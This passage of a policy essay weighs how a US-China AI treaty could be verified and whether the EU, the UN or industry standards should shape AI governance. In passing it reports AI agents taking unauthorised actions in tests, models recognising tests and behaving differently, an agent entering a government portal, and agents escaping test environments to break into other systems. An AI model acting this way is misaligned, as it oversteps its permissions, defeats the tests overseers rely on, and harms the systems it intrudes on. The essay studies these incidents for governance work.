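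These checks would in principle reveal less than any other way of inspecting the inside of a data centre, but each side would worry about what else the device did. The MIRI draft allows for remote deactivation, and Chinese authorities already prefer weaker Huawei chips to ones that Washington could cut off. The two countries would probably have to design the device together and each inspect the finished chips, which would take longer than if one country designed it alone.

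Whistleblowers can expose violations that technical monitoring misses, such as a false declaration, a hidden laboratory or a company ignoring a research ban. A secret project would need relatively few people to stay silent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to frontier models. They want treaty members to protect informants from retaliation, cancel any contract that would silence them and offer asylum to them and their families. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers in each other's countries.

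Governments could pass whistleblower protections quickly, but they would not work equally well everywhere. An engineer in California can talk to a reporter and hire a lawyer, while one in Hangzhou who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prison, whatever the treaty promised. The sceptics' fear that an agreement would bind only the United States therefore applies most strongly to checking compliance through whistleblowers. Informants also know trade secrets and military plans, so American and Chinese intelligence services would be tempted to use the reporting channel to recruit spies.

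Company records are the newest possibility for checking compliance. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version of their system would not survive the pressure to cheat under a real slowdown, but believe that extra audits could hold the error to about 6%. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about as much computing power as 1.1 million H100s, so auditors who were off by 6% there could overlook the equivalent of 66,000 chips.

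### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Whether 66,000 chips matter depends on how many a dangerous model needs. A single H100 can perform almost 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14. A training run of 10^26 operations then works out as follows:

- The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11, seconds of work by a single chip.
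- Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
- Dividing the first number by the second gives about 32,000 chips.

A developer willing to take a year needs only about 8,000 chips. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the 90-day run needs about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

However, developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number required falls to a third each year. In the later paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls to about a sixth. At either rate, the number of chips needed to match today's 10^26-operation model in 90 days of training would shrink quickly.

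| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 900 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 150 |

At the faster rate, the run falls below the 10,000 chips that intelligence agencies can probably find within a year. After two years it needs little more than one megawatt, about as much as a large office building. Developers who are catching up may improve even faster than the leaders. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests they gain sixtyfold a year, although a commenter objected that the figure depends heavily on a few unusually wasteful models.

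Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A treaty that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations, or one that used the threshold in California's law, would have allowed most of these models.

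In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and guessed that its next large run might take 1.5 × 10^27 operations. By the same arithmetic, that would occupy about 480,000 chips for 90 days. If Nesov is right, a limit of 10^26 could still stop the largest step planned for 2027, but it would not stop developers from reaching the same capability with less compute a year or two later.

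Governments could respond by lowering the limit. Miotti and Wasil proposed meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review it, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" that needs regular revision. But to keep up with sixfold gains, the parties would have to cut the limit from 10^26 to below 5 × 10^23 within three years. The MIRI draft starts near that level, at 10^24, and so has a larger safety margin. However, a violation of that lower limit would need only about 320 chips for 90 days, few enough to escape detection by satellite, so the draft would require clusters as small as 16 chips to be registered.

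They could also try to slow the gains themselves, which is the purpose of the ban on research. Limits on computing power alone would not be enough. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that researchers could have developed about half of the training methods behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with only eight H100 chips. A government would therefore have to monitor people and their ideas, which is harder than monitoring data centers and much less compatible with a free society.

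Scher and colleagues at MIRI also assumed, in August 2025, that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. That assumption no longer holds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported that AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. A treaty signed now would have to control what companies do with finished models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to verify.

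### Which red lines could be checked now

The red lines that supporters have proposed differ greatly in what an outsider would have to observe.

| Red line | Could the other country check it now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No new data centre above an agreed size | Mostly, for sites with more than about 10,000 chips | Better estimates of the chips inside |
| No training run above 10^26 operations | Partly, at declared sites with inspectors present | A reliable way to tell training from ordinary use |
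| No training run above 10^24 operations | No | A way to find clusters of a few hundred chips |
| No public release of a model that gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | Partly, because testers can examine a released model | Agreed tests and pass marks; access before release |
| No AI that copies or improves itself without human approval | No, because it would happen inside a company | Trusted access to internal records |
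| No research that makes training much cheaper | No | A clear definition, and a way to detect work by small teams |

Tests can more easily prove that a model has broken a limit than that it never will. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites a British government report of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled tests. Each action is good evidence that the developers' controls failed. A test that found no such actions would be weaker evidence of safety, because the testers might have asked the wrong questions or the model might have recognised the test and behaved differently.

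The United States and China could verify a limit on very large data centres fairly soon. Such a limit would slow the biggest training runs. It would be easiest for China to accept, because China has fewer sites of that size and would give up less than the United States. Neither government could yet verify a lasting ban on superintelligence, because they would have to detect ever smaller numbers of chips, and some of the decisive work needs hardly any.

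Better chip security would help most with training limits, and researchers could work on it before any treaty exists. They also need ways to rerun a company's declared jobs without seeing its model or data, and to recognise reinforcement learning from the outside. For limits on behaviour, it would be most useful to develop tests that a model can't recognise as tests, and records of AI-led research that an auditor could trust.

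Much of this is still theory, and a modest experiment could test it. American and Chinese engineers could set up a few hundred ordinary chips in a third country, let one team try to hide a forbidden training run among permitted jobs, and see how often the other team found it. Neither government would have to reveal a frontier model or a military site, and negotiators would have a measured detection rate to discuss.

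## The case for including the European Union and the United Nations

Supporters of including the EU and the UN think that a deal between only the United States and China would be unfair and work badly. Even a strict agreement would bind only those two countries. A French company could still train a model that the agreement prohibited, using chips rented from a data centre in the Gulf. American and Chinese negotiators would also be writing rules without the EU, which has the most extensive AI law, and without some 160 other countries that the rules would affect.

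On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after an American export control decision. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access because of a purely domestic American decision, with no European say or right of appeal, and added that the cut-off had applied to all users. If Washington and Beijing agreed between themselves on which models were too dangerous to release, other countries could also lose access without having a say.

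The practical argument for including Europe is strongest for limits on computing power, because ASML's monopoly means that a cap on chips would depend partly on Dutch export decisions. Yet the MIRI draft treaty would let the EU join discussions only by invitation. The argument is weaker for an incident channel, because two governments can warn each other without a third.

### Three ways to widen the talks

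The United States, the EU and China could meet as a group of three. The EU could instead hold separate talks with the United States and with China, while those two also talk to each other. Or all three could work through the UN, where every country has a seat.

Explicit proposals for a group of three are rare. None of the three governments appears to have made one, and most think tanks recommend either US-China talks or something much broader. Tech Policy Press's *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, for example, starts from European priorities but aims for a global agreement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve all three sides, but they are unofficial.

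Each power probably has its own reason for not proposing three-way talks. The United States tends to see the EU as a regulator of American companies, not as an equal in AI. China prefers the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries. The EU usually favours multilateral rules, and it would have to agree on a position with its 27 member states before joining the talks.

A three-way forum could still help with handling incidents. Because the AI Act requires incident reports and American federal law generally does not, the Commission could hear about an American company's accident before the US government did. The Act also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an arrangement to protect it. The three powers could begin with such an arrangement and a common form for incident notices.

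Suppose criminals use a Chinese open-weight model, running on rented American servers, to shut down a hospital in Lyon. The US-China channel gives neither government a reason to contact France. French investigators would need help from both governments and would have to ask each separately. With a common form, they could send both the same notice.

### Europe's talks with China

The EU and China have a senior channel that covers AI, but they have rarely used it. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, and the Chinese vice-premier Liu He held the first High-level Digital Dialogue in September 2020, with AI, technical standards and product safety on the agenda. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the restart of the dialogue on a visit to Beijing in April 2023. The second meeting took place there that September, between Věra Jourová, another Commission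 vice-president, and the vice-premier Zhang Guoqing.

According to the European Commission, its delegation presented the AI Act, which was still a bill, and stressed respect for human rights. The two sides exchanged views on AI but announced no agreement on it. The Commission and China's customs administration did sign an action plan on unsafe products sold online, under which they would exchange information quickly and hold regular workshops.

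That plan is a better model for AI than the exchange of views. It named the two responsible agencies and gave them a specific task, which the public texts on the US-China incident channel still don't do. It also didn't require the EU and China to agree on politics. An equivalent for AI could cover faulty models instead of faulty goods, though officials would find it harder to decide what counts as a fault.

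The two sides also agreed in 2023 to revive a technical dialogue on information technology, which began in 2009 but had not met since 2020. It is unclear whether the High-level Digital Dialogue has met again. In August 2024 the EU and China opened separate talks on moving data across borders, which European companies in China have long complained about. Their summit in Beijing in July 2025 produced a joint statement on climate but none on AI.

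There is Chinese interest in closer talks. An article in China Daily (2025), published just before that summit, called for more dialogue between institutions and for aligned standards. It also acknowledged that European policymakers worry that Chinese models carry preferences that conflict with EU ethical norms.

Britain has taken a more direct route, holding a dialogue with China specifically on AI in May 2026. It is better placed than the EU to discuss how models fail, because its AI Security Institute has tested a leading Chinese model and it can speak for itself on defence and intelligence, which the Commission can't do for the EU's members. But Britain has a smaller market and no equivalent of the AI Act, so it has less power than the EU to make a company fix its models.

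### Europe's talks with the United States

The EU and the United States once had a much more active forum, the Trade and Technology Council, which they created in 2021, Joe Biden's first year in office. Senior ministers and commissioners met six times through April 2024. The council's AI work was mostly technical. In December 2022 it adopted a joint roadmap on how to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, and in May 2023 it published shared definitions of 65 AI terms. A separate arrangement from January 2023 covered joint research on uses of AI such as weather forecasting and managing electricity grids.

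The council also helped start a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 group of rich democracies adopted in October 2023. At its last meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, the two sides set up a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. None of this committed either side to the other's rules, and while the council was active the EU wrote an AI law that the United States had no plan to copy.

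China was not part of the council, but some of the council's work concerned China. In 2023, *Instead of blocking China’s tech development, US and EU can learn*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, predicted that an upcoming meeting would focus on export controls and on limiting investment that could help strategic rivals. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to be skeptical if Europeans offered to act as a neutral third party.

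The council lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office, and trade and supply arrangements have taken over some of its work. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work with Washington on keeping sensitive technology away from "destinations of concern". After Anthropic's models went offline in June 2026, von der Leyen told leaders at the G7 summit in Évian, France, that the United States and the EU needed to be "strong partners" in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Incident sharing also came up at the summit.

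About a week later the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition, as did Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. In *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026), the Dutch government presented membership as a way to strengthen economic security and keep the country's leading role in chips. The EU-US relationship has therefore shifted from common definitions of risk towards secure supplies and access to models. This ties Europe more closely to Washington economically but makes the EU a less convincing mediator with Beijing.

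### Who has endorsed what

The three powers have often endorsed the same texts at larger meetings. The record since 2023 shows which kinds of text they can all accept.

| Text | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored | Member states supported |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
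| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed | Member states supported |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Call for control of frontier AI, September 2026 | Had not signed a day after its launch | Had not signed a day after its launch | Commission signed |

The two UN resolutions on AI in 2024 are an example of how the United States and China can cooperate. The American resolution, on promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Chinese one, on helping poorer countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure, had more than 140. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither is binding or covers military AI, which made it easier for each government to support the other's resolution.

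At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China and the EU, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said that the text did not deal clearly enough with global governance and national security.

A year later in New Delhi, 86 countries, this time including the United States, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration. It focused on access to AI and its benefits, and relied on voluntary measures. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The American position is consistent if one distinguishes a shared statement from a body that could supervise American companies. All three powers can sign shared statements,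 but so far they have done so mainly when the statements required nothing of them.

The appeal of September 2026 did ask for something costly. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, wrote that frontier AI posed serious risks if countries did not manage it properly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, listed three requests:

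- Companies should test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess them.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and call countries together when AI passed agreed thresholds.

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the appeal by 22 September. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Australia, where an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal in June. The United States, China, France, Britain, Japan and India had not signed. In Norway, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reported experts' criticism that the appeal was toothless, and quoted Professor Morten Goodwin as saying it had no real power.

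That criticism is fair, since no signatory promised to keep untested models out of its market. But the appeal shows that a sizeable group of countries wants more than another statement of principles. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

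### The UN dialogue in Geneva

Unlike these smaller groups, the UN gives every country a seat. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argued that the UN must lead on global AI governance and recommended an inclusive process that would produce action. In August 2025, the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue for governments and others, and a panel of 40 scientists to supply evidence.

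The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

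A government with few data centres and no AI developer of its own may care more about getting access to a model than about how an American company contains it. To turn the Dialogue into a safety forum, negotiators might therefore have to offer training and computing power to win support for incident reports or testing. China already appealed to such governments' priorities in its 2024 resolution.

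The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, spoke for the EU. In the published speech, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), Viola called for independent scientific evidence, timely sharing of information and cross-border preparation, and warned against a race to the bottom. Viola did not propose a treaty or three-way talks, and suggested judging the Dialogue by whether it clarified the issues and whether participants kept working together.

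By that modest standard, the meeting did reasonably well. In a later private discussion, some participants told Tanner and colleagues' forum that the Geneva meeting had given poorer countries their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the debate abstract. The Dialogue's future is uncertain because it currently has permission to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year mandate.

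The powers already disagree about the panel. When the General Assembly approved its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This should make the report harder to dismiss as a plan for world regulation, but it leaves governments to decide how to respond.

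The UN Security Council gives the United States and China a much smaller forum, with 15 members. At a high-level meeting there on 23 September, Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted fast incident reporting and secure ways to share warnings about new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

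A common definition would also help the bilateral channel, since Washington and Beijing have not published one. They could adopt a definition written by UN experts without letting the UN run the channel. But both have vetoes in the UN Security Council, so the Council couldn't compel either to send a warning.

### China's proposed organisation

China says it supports a central role for the UN, but it is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. Chinese officials describe it as a Shanghai-based organization where countries can cooperate on innovation, and have not presented it as a regulator that would inspect laboratories.

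At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation, as Tanner and colleagues reported. That is about 15% of the UN's membership. The organisation is now more than a proposal, but it may not yet have staff, money or an agreed programme. Chinese officials also published a broader plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security.

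The organisation could be valuable to countries that want cheaper models or help with training engineers. It might also give Beijing a larger say in what counts as safe and spread Chinese standards, since countries that accept the help may accept the standards along with it. The United States takes a similar approach. Besides Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June summit, it persuaded 34 countries to sign a statement supporting pro-growth AI policy.

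This competition for members makes a UN agreement harder, because both powers can now turn to groups where they set more of the agenda. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China in September as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, in contrast to the United States. That is a useful starting point for negotiation, but Beijing has not said which limits on its own companies it would accept, so its support for the UN commits it to little so far.

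### How much leverage Europe has

The strongest reason to include the European Union is its market. The largest fine the Commission can impose on the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of annual worldwide turnover, or about 11 days of sales. A large American developer could afford to pay that once, so the threat of losing European customers is more serious.

European market power works much better for securing safeguards than for capping development. Suppose a developer earns €40 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU. The largest fine would be €1.2 billion, and leaving the European market would cost it €10 billion in annual sales. It would probably spend a few hundred million euros on better testing to avoid either. But if a rule prevented it from building its next model at all, it might leave and keep its other €30 billion in sales.

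Companies also have some power over Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If European businesses came to depend on a model and its provider threatened to withdraw it, the Commission would be under pressure to compromise. The Commission has even less power over Chinese developers that publish their weights. It can order a company to stop offering a model, but copies will remain on computers across the continent.

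Europe's small share of frontier AI weakens it further. The UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The EU shares the remaining 10% with everyone else. The EU therefore has little to offer in a deal where each side slows its own frontier developers, though ASML gives the Netherlands some influence over everyone's supply of chips.

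EU leaders held their first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, after briefings from Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, noted that a plan for seven very large data centres had stalled in a dispute over the EU's next long-term budget. Von der Leyen expected those sites to attract about €30 billion, and estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider ambitions of technological independence.

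International talks were a smaller part of the day. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed cooperation on AI governance and said that the EU would return to the subject in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The leaders did not announce a request to join the US-China dialogue, and the EU can hardly expect an invitation without asking for one.

The Commission may soon show how far its legal powers reach. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked the companies in the autumn how they contained and tested their models. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption places such tests outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates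 OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

If the Commission wins that argument, it could require information about accidents inside American laboratories that the US government might not get, which would be a strong reason to include the Commission in work on incidents. If it loses, its authority would begin too late to cover some of the most worrying cases. Either way, the Trump administration could treat an investigation as an attack on American companies and become less willing to include the EU in talks.

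The EU has also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by 16 months. The delay does not affect the EU's powers over general-purpose models, but foreign companies may conclude that they can win concessions by waiting.

### Would more parties make agreement harder?

The simplest objection is that every new party can block a text. Suppose each party has a 90% chance of accepting a particular clause, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 81% with two parties, 73% with three, and about 5% with the 28 countries and the EU that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Real governments influence each other and trade concessions, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why large meetings tend to produce vague texts.

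They also suggest that adding the EU would complicate negotiations much less than adding every country. But the EU doesn't always act as one party. The Commission can enforce the AI Act by itself, but all 27 members must normally agree on common foreign policy, and each controls its own armed forces. A three-way agreement on product testing would therefore be far easier to negotiate than one that touched on military AI.

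China may also object to a three-way format. It has refused to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, and it could suspect that Washington and Brussels would side against it on AI. The EU's membership of Pax Silica gives that suspicion some basis. Beijing might accept a meeting on incident reports more readily than one on chips, where the EU and the United States have promised to coordinate.

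Differences over values are more serious. Camp and Bachman listed them, along with disagreement over the UN's role, among the obstacles to US-Chinese cooperation. Adding Europe would make these differences more prominent, because the EU wants human rights and surveillance on the agenda. Neither the EU nor China is likely to give way. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, while China's rules require generated content to reflect "socialist core values", as Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) noted.

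Negotiators can leave disagreements over subjects such as facial recognition out of a technical agreement. A hospital needs a warning about an escaped AI agent whatever its government thinks of those subjects, and the EU has worked with Chinese customs on dangerous products despite similar disagreements. Cooperation presented as safety work could still help a government control speech, for example if the government used a shared incident system to collect information about critics. The parties would need to restrict notices to technical facts, and the EU should refuse to exchange personal data through the system.

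The hardest objection to answer is that the United States rejects global rules. A wider agreement on frontier models can't do much if the country with the strongest models stays out. European supporters sometimes hope that the United States will join once enough other countries have signed, but the Paris summit and the vote on the UN panel suggest that Trump is willing to be in a small minority.

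However, Washington has made exceptions for narrow projects. At the UN in September 2025, Trump offered to lead work on an AI system to help verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. Amodei proposed a similar kind of agreement a year later. The president's dislike of supervision does not rule out an international project that he considers useful to the United States.

The next chance for an agreement may come through the G20, which includes the United States, China and the EU. Britain takes over its presidency after the Miami summit, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement. He would be most likely to succeed with a common form for reporting incidents or a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. Mandatory tests and a supervisory body, the central requests of the September appeal, would probably have to wait.

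## The case for letting companies' consensus set the standards

While governments negotiate, AI companies are already testing models, securing their weights and deciding when to release them. Supporters of company-led standards want to build on those practices. They argue that developers know their models better than any ministry, can change a test within days and already work across borders. If the leading companies agree on how to test a model or report an accident, their customers will come to expect those methods, and governments can write them into law later.

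In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, argued that any system of rules that left out the companies was "doomed to fail". They wanted companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI alongside states, but with governments keeping a final veto. They did not think voluntary pledges could replace binding law.

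Later advocates have been similarly cautious. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, hoped that American and Chinese companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until their governments built something permanent. Brookings (2025) argued that only a distributed network of institutions, including standards bodies, could respond quickly enough to AI.

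The history of safety frameworks is good evidence for this view. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to what its models could do, and OpenAI adopted a similar one that December. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. By the end of 2025 such frameworks were part of both the EU's code of practice and California's law, and METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates models, had drafted a sample framework that drew on both.

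However, governments did much to bring about this consensus. Britain and South Korea recruited the companies in 2024, and the EU's code exists because of the AI Act. China's government also helped shape the consensus there from the start, through its industry ministry, which guides the country's AI Industry Alliance. In a draft pledge, translated into English in New America's *Translation* (2019), the alliance asked companies to discipline themselves. Singer reports that the alliance's recommendations later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

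### What companies have promised

Companies have made their main promises about frontier models in three texts. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies from six countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). That December, Chinese companies signed their own version, which the AGORA database reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The EU's code followed in July 2025, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the companies that have signed it.

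| | Seoul commitments | Chinese alliance's commitments | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16: nine American, two South Korean, two Emirati, one each from Canada, France and China | 17, all Chinese, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent | 26, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI; no Chinese company |
| Testing | Attack the model to look for severe risks, with outside help | Attack the model before each release or update | Evaluate the model before launch and throughout its life |
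| Limit on risk | Thresholds beyond which a risk is "intolerable" | "Realistic" baselines | Criteria for acceptable risk |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop | Add safeguards, reassess and decide whether to proceed |
| Who receives the details | The public; home governments for sensitive matters | The public and other interested parties | The EU's AI Office; the public in summary where necessary |
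| Serious incidents | No specific duty to report | An emergency plan for infrastructure | Report to the AI Office without undue delay |

Singer found the wording of the Seoul and Chinese commitments so similar that the Chinese drafters probably worked from the Seoul text. In both, companies promised to attack their own models to find faults, describe what the models can and cannot do, and put named people or teams in charge of safety.

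The biggest difference is that companies agreed in Seoul to abandon a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds (full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), while Chinese companies made no such promise. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to show it was not overregulating AI. The Chinese companies went further on data and infrastructure security, and on precautions when publishing open models.

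Chinese industry moved closer to the Seoul text in July 2025. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) added promises to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk fields and to share experience with other countries. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank that led the work, planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. The revised framework still did not set a point at which a company must stop.

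The two sets of commitments also share some signatories. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul, and MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 2025, when Nvidia and the American start-up Magic brought the total to 20. All three Chinese companies also signed the Chinese commitments. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model worried British and American testers in 2026 because of its weak safeguards, had signed neither text as of February 2025.

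### The EU code as a common standard

The EU code is more detailed than the other two texts and is backed by a law, the AI Act. A company can refuse to sign the code, but it must then show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A signatory with one of the most advanced models must write a safety framework and confirm it at least two weeks before launch. It then identifies the risks, tests for them, decides whether they are acceptable and sends the AI Office a report. The experts who led the drafting of these rules called them a possible starting point for global standards, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected the rules to cover only five to 15 companies, few enough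 to make a worldwide agreement among them plausible.

But even the American companies did not all agree. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. The Commission now lists 21 full signatories, fewer than the 26 Kroet (2025) reported at the launch, and the list still includes no Chinese developer.

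Chinese companies have not signed the code, but the models they release can affect what signatories have to do. The code requires companies to protect the weights of their most advanced models, except for any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is sensible, since a thief could simply download the better model. However, it means that when a Chinese company publishes a stronger open model, some signatories may no longer have to protect their weaker ones.

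Companies sign more readily when the subject is less contentious. The European Commission (2026) announced that, by the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content. They included Meta and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). China has its own labelling law, so a technical agreement on labels could save companies from doing the same work twice.

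### How a standard is made

Pledges can change whenever the companies like. Formal standards are more stable, and the main international ones for AI come from a committee called SC 42. Two standards organisations, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), run it jointly. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems. ISO describes the process, and the AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) gives the main dates for this standard:

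1. **Proposal.** National standards bodies vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority of the committee's participating members must agree, and at least five must nominate experts. ISO/IEC 42001 entered its early drafting stage in August 2020.
2. **Working draft.** The experts write the text. They include company employees, but officially act as independent experts and not as national delegates.
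3. **Committee draft.** The national bodies comment, and the experts revise the text until the committee reaches consensus.
4. **Enquiry.** All full ISO members may vote. Two thirds of the participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. ISO/IEC 42001 reached the draft stage in November 2022.
5. **Final vote.** Members have two months to vote yes or no, under the same thresholds. The final draft was dated September 2023.
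6. **Publication.** ISO/IEC 42001 came out on 18 December 2023.

Each country has one vote. If 36 participating members and no one else voted, the standard would need 24 votes in favor, and ten votes against would block it. Unlike in the UN Security Council, neither the United States nor China could block it alone, but ten European countries voting together could.

This process took more than three years, which weakens the claim that companies move faster than diplomats. ChatGPT appeared three weeks after ISO/IEC 42001 reached the draft stage. By comparison, independent experts drafted the EU code in nine months. ISO and IEC replaced their separate procedural rules with a single set in October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), but national bodies still need time to consult and vote.

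Companies can seek certification once a standard is published. An accreditation body first approves an auditing firm, which then examines the company. Oracle, for example, got its certificate from Schellman, an auditor accredited by the American national accreditation board. The auditor later returns to check on the company. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says it received its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first follow-up audit a year later.

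American and Chinese companies have both adopted the standard. The state-owned China Quality Certification Centre (CQC, 2024) issued what it said was its first such certificate to Alibaba Cloud in August 2024, and Anthropic (2025) received one in January 2025. The Swiss auditor SGS (2026) certified Huawei, which the United States treats as a security threat, in March 2026. Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI are also certified, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark".

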